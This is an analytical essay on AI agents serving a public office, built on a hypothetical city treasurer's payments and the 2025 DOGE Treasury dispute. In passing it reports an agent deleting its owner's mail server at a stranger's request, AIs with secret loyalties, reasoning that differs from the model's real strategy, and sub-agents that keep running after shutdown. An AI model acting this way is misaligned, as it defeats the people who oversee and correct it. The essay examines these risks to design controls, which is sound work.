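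These rules overlap but don't match. If Adams asks the city's AI to plan her holiday, she may not be breaking any law, but her holiday isn't the treasurer's business. The rule about official purposes excludes her request more clearly than the rule about legality. If the council ordered the treasurer to spend pension money on roads, the order would be official but might be illegal. Davidson and colleagues recommend both rules.

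Neither proposal presents access control as a precedent for an AI that serves an office. Davidson and colleagues recommend strong access controls and separation of duties, but to stop insiders from tampering with AI models during development. O'Keefe and colleagues take their precedents from law, such as the invention of corporate personhood. They discuss earlier plans to translate legal rules into computer code mainly to explain that this step is no longer necessary, because leading AI systems can now reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability.

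### Objections to an AI that judges orders

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent could have legal duties without having rights or being a legal person. They reply to the objection that an AI system is a tool, and that tools can't have duties. We blame the stabber, not the knife, they say, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would remain responsible, because they would have to ensure that their agents followed the law.

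The proposal builds on agency law, which covers people who act on others' behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that agency law assumes human agents have their own obligation to follow the law. This obligation stops the person they work for from profiting by having them harm others. If Adams replaces Baker, a human agent, with a program that has no such obligation, the assumption fails.

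This is a good argument for giving the program an obligation, but Baker also risks dismissal or prison for breaking the law. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, note that an AI can't be accountable in the way an employee is, because nobody can punish it. The city would have to rely on the AI's training and on punishing the people responsible for the AI.

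Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that these concepts don't transfer easily to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring an AI's state of mind from observable facts, as courts do with people. For example, an AI might count as knowing anything in its input. Under that rule, if the kitchen builder's invoice gave Adams's home address, the AI would count as knowing that the builder had worked there.

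They also suggest using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Reid and colleagues agree that this is one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decision, but warn that the written reasoning can differ from the strategy the model actually follows.

*Legal Alignment* also warns that some actions that are harmless when people take them could cause damage when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale. An AI could therefore obey every law written for people and still do harm.

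Ambiguous orders are difficult for both proposals. Suppose Adams takes a supplier to dinner and asks the AI to reimburse her. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways in which an AI could interpret its rules:

- It could infer what the authors of the rules meant. This would give the authors too much power, since they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- It could predict what an appointed committee would decide. If powerful AI systems everywhere deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup.
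- It could decide for itself what a reasonable reading would be. It might then accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

The paper doesn't choose one of these, but recommends very extensive testing of rules and models on unusual cases before relying on them. The committee seems less dangerous in a city than in an army, because the council or a court could overrule the city's lawyers if they gave an absurd answer about the dinner.

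Legal scholars have not settled these questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without presenting their views as a consensus. O'Keefe is the institute's director of research, so the workshop was not an independent test of his proposal.

### Four requests to the treasurer's AI

Suppose the city gives the treasurer's office an AI agent that can make payments. Consider four separate requests:

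1. Adams, the current treasurer, asks the agent to pay $8,400 to a supplier who has delivered gravel to the city.
2. The council dismissed Adams on Friday. On Monday she asks the agent for another payment to the gravel supplier.
3. Adams is ill, and the city has asked Baker to stand in for her. Baker asks the agent to pay the city's wages.
4. Adams, back in office, asks the agent to pay $8,400 to a builder with a current city contract. His invoice is for repairs to the staff canteen, but he did the work in her kitchen.

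If ordinary software checks the person's authority before the agent acts, the main kinds of access control give these results:

| Request | Roles | "Speaks for" | Attributes | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams pays the gravel supplier | allowed | allowed | allowed, if the amount and time fit the rule | allowed |
| Adams asks after her dismissal | refused, once someone removes her from the role | refused, once her last countersignature expires | refused, once someone updates her record | refused, once the registrar has her forwarder switched off |
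| Baker stands in for Adams | allowed, if Baker has a role that covers wages | allowed, if the registrar certifies Baker | allowed, if a rule covers stand-ins | allowed, if Baker has a working forwarder |
| Adams pays for her kitchen | allowed | allowed | allowed, unless a record the rule requires is missing | allowed |

All four methods can refuse Adams after her dismissal, but only once news of it reaches the system. That may take half an hour with countersignatures, or never happen if an administrator forgets to edit a list. The AI's judgement doesn't help much, because it has to learn about the dismissal from the same records.

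Letting a model decide whose orders to follow is also risky. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, and concludes that today's agents lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication that accountability depends on.

Baker's request depends on how precisely the city can describe a stand-in. Under role-based access control, the static separation rule stops an administrator from assigning a clerk the treasurer role, so the city would need a special role for paying wages or a different stand-in. If the registrar certifies that Baker speaks for the Treasurer without limits, everything Baker signs counts as a statement by the treasurer. An attribute rule or a forwarder could restrict Baker to wages and to the weeks when Adams is away.

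The payment for the kitchen passes because the software receives the same information as it did for the gravel and doesn't check the purpose. If another department had to confirm the canteen repairs, Adams would only need an accomplice there.

An AI that can read the office's correspondence might do better. Suppose the builder has emailed Adams at work to ask which tiles she wants in her kitchen. Role and attribute rules can't use this message, but a language model could compare it with the invoice and ask why the dates and amounts match. This is the best case for the two proposals, because the AI's judgement would help where access control can do little.

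Adams could easily avoid this by writing to the builder from her private account, leaving the AI with only the false invoice. The AI could also wrongly suspect fraud, since the builder may really have repaired the canteen while Adams paid him separately for her kitchen. The AI would be sensible to hold a suspicious payment and ask Chen to look into it. There is little evidence of how well current models would do this, since most tests of agents don't specify whom the agent serves or its role.

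The AI's judgement should also be able to remove permissions but not grant them, like the attribute rules in the role-centric design of 2010. If the AI could approve a payment because it seemed official, even though the access rules block it, a persuasive email would be enough to get around the rules.

### Duties and the list of officeholders

Access rules determine what people may do, but an office also has duties. The city has to pay wages at the end of the month whether or not Adams remembers to ask. If she tells the AI to keep putting off a critic's tax refund, the AI sends no request to the payment system, so the access-control software has nothing to check.

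O'Keefe and colleagues come closer to covering this, because they want AI agents to have legal duties. If the law requires the city to pay refunds within 60 days, a law-following AI would have a reason to object on day 59 if a refund were still unpaid. But an AI that only refuses illegal orders would not pay the refund until somebody told it to.

A pattern of acts may also be an abuse even if each act is lawful. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and that cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. If Adams has the AI audit only her critics, each audit may be within her powers. To find the abuse, someone would have to compare the people she audited with those she didn't.

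Access control also treats its list of officeholders as correct, so whoever can edit the list can decide whose orders count. In an office run by people, a false entry has limited effects. If a personnel officer secretly enters a friend as treasurer, Baker and Chen will wonder why a stranger is giving them orders. An AI that relies on the list would obey the stranger at once, in all its work. Editing the list therefore gives a person more power as the AI takes over more of the office's work.

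Someone could also change the AI itself. Davidson and colleagues warn of AIs with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but work for someone else. The city's list could be accurate while its AI favoured a supplier chosen by the person who trained it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent auditors examine a model's internal workings and training data, and that several people review the code used to develop it.

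They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training. If the fingerprint later changes, somebody has altered the model. The fingerprint is similar to the digests Lampson and colleagues used to identify programs. It can't detect a loyalty that was already in the model when it was recorded.

### Tasks that outlast the officeholder

When Diaz replaces Adams, an AI agent may still have Adams's notes, scheduled jobs and unfinished tasks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. The agent stores the instruction but not the reason for it, and continues after the person who gave it has moved on. For example, in March Adams might tell the AI to pay one builder on the day his invoices arrive, because the builder is short of cash. If the AI is still doing this in September, Diaz may not know about the arrangement or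 why it began.

*Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. It warns that these figures are rough, because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners are terrified of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" without a clear human owner who could stop them.

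Reid and colleagues describe a similar failure among AI agents. A supervisor agent launches other agents and gives them tasks. Someone then shuts the supervisor down, but the other agents keep running without anyone knowing or controlling them. The supervisor here is a program and not a human officeholder, and the report describes how the failure works without giving a case in which it happened. It recommends three controls:

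- When the supervisor shuts down, it signals all the agents below it to shut down too.
- Each agent has a time limit, so it stops even if the signal never arrives.
- The platform limits how many agents can run at once and how many resources they can use.

When a treasurer leaves, shutting down all of the AI's tasks would be a mistake. Adams may have started one agent to prepare the June wages and another to compare prices for kitchen tiles. The wages are the office's business and have to continue, but the search for tiles should never have started and should stop. The city can tell the two apart only if the AI records whom each task is for when the task begins. The capability design similarly had to keep Baker's own permissions separate from Adams's.

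Reid and colleagues also recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay or when one agent passes work to another. If Adams starts a task on Friday that makes a payment on Monday, the software would check on Monday that somebody with current authority wants the payment. Tallam's design would rely on the authority Adams had on Friday.

But checking only whether Adams is still treasurer would cancel every proper payment she ordered in her last week, even though an office's decisions normally remain valid after the officeholder leaves. Diaz would have to review the unfinished tasks and decide which ones the office should still carry out.

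The register of agents proposed in *Who Can Say No?* would make this easier. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by the owner, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless renewed. The city could name both the treasurer's office and its current holder as the owner, so that Diaz inherits the list when she takes over.

Agents working across several organisations are harder to stop. Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, but these don't suit long-running agents because someone has to keep reissuing the credentials. Lampson and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their countersignatures.

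*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, considers agents whose owner has died or lost the keys that control them. Nobody monitors or corrects these agents, but markets and other people's behaviour still influence what they do. An AI that serves an office has an advantage over them, because the city can appoint another treasurer. But if replacing Adams takes a month, the AI will still be serving the office with nobody to notice its mistakes. The city could appoint an acting treasurer, or limit the AI to routine payments until Diaz arrives.

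### Outside checks and several approvers

Defenders of office-bound AI can reply that the city doesn't have to rely on one list, one officeholder or the AI's own judgement. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if a country put all its advanced AI development into one project, the legislature could approve appointments to and removals from the top positions. Especially important decisions could require approval from several of those officials or from the legislature. In the city, the AI could accept a new treasurer only after the council had confirmed her, so the personnel officer couldn't install an accomplice alone. Large payments could also need a second official's approval.

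For payments with a hidden purpose, the most useful suggestion is to review the AI's work later. Davidson and colleagues want developers to log how people use AI systems and compare the logs with each user's role and duties, because some misuse becomes clear only over many sessions. One payment for canteen repairs looks normal, but Chen might question one every month.

They also propose a remote off-switch for AI weapons that works by simple, fixed rules and doesn't depend on the AI system's cooperation. A city could put a similar switch on its payment agent and give control of it to someone other than the treasurer.

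These checks work only if people have time for them. Reid and colleagues warn that when an AI system sends people too many decisions, they begin to approve them automatically and may lose the skills they need to judge them. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the system down when the queue exceeds it. Organisations should also insert known errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. If Chen planted ten false invoices a month and the second official approved eight of them, the city would know that the second review was catching few errors.

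Requiring more approvers does less to make officials perform their duties than to prevent them from misusing their powers. A second official can stop Adams from paying her builder but can't make her pay the refund she is holding back, and each additional approver is another person who can delay the refund. The city needs a deadline that triggers the payment automatically, or at least a warning to someone outside the treasurer's office.

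Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They reply that some, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, can't be removed by one party alone, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second point also applies to small abuses. A treasurer who would never forge a council vote might still pay for her kitchen with public money if it took only one message to an AI.

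### The Treasury payment systems in 2025

A 2025 dispute in the United States showed that a computer and a court can treat the same access differently. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes most federal payments. Early that year, the Treasury gave a small team linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to the bureau's systems. The Trump administration had created DOGE to cut spending and modernise government technology. Nineteen states sued in *New York v. Trump*, and a retirees' organisation and two unions sued separately in *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent*.

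The states argued that the Treasury had no lawful basis for opening the systems to this team. They said the access put their bank details and other confidential information at risk and could let the team block payments that Congress had approved. The government replied that the team members were Treasury employees who needed the access to find improper payments and modernise old systems. It also argued that the Treasury had safeguards in place, and that judges shouldn't decide which staff a cabinet secretary may rely on.

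Officials had said that the team's access was read-only. But Joseph Gioeli, a deputy commissioner at the bureau, said in a sworn court statement that staff had mistakenly given one team member, Marko Elez, permission to change data in a payment database. Staff discovered the error the next day, and the bureau found no sign that he had used the permission.

The computer would have treated a change by Elez as authorized because the permission was in its records. Staff could identify the mistake only by comparing those records with the officials' decision. Correcting it made the records match the decision, but didn't show that the decision was lawful.

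The judges considered that question and reached different results. On 21 February 2025, Judge Jeannette Vargas barred the Treasury from giving the team access while the states' case continued. She found that the states were likely to show that the Treasury had granted the access arbitrarily. In April she allowed one team member access after the Treasury provided information about his training and vetting. In the other case, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused a similar order on 7 March because the organisations hadn't shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm. These rulings were preliminary and didn't settle whether the access was lawful.

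An AI agent running the payment system would have followed an order from Elez to change the data if it obeyed anyone with a valid permission. If it had judged for itself whether the access was legal, it would have had to take a side before any court had ruled. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and don't have a firm answer. The AI could follow court orders once judges had made them, but someone would still have to enter each order into the system and remove the permissions it prohibited.
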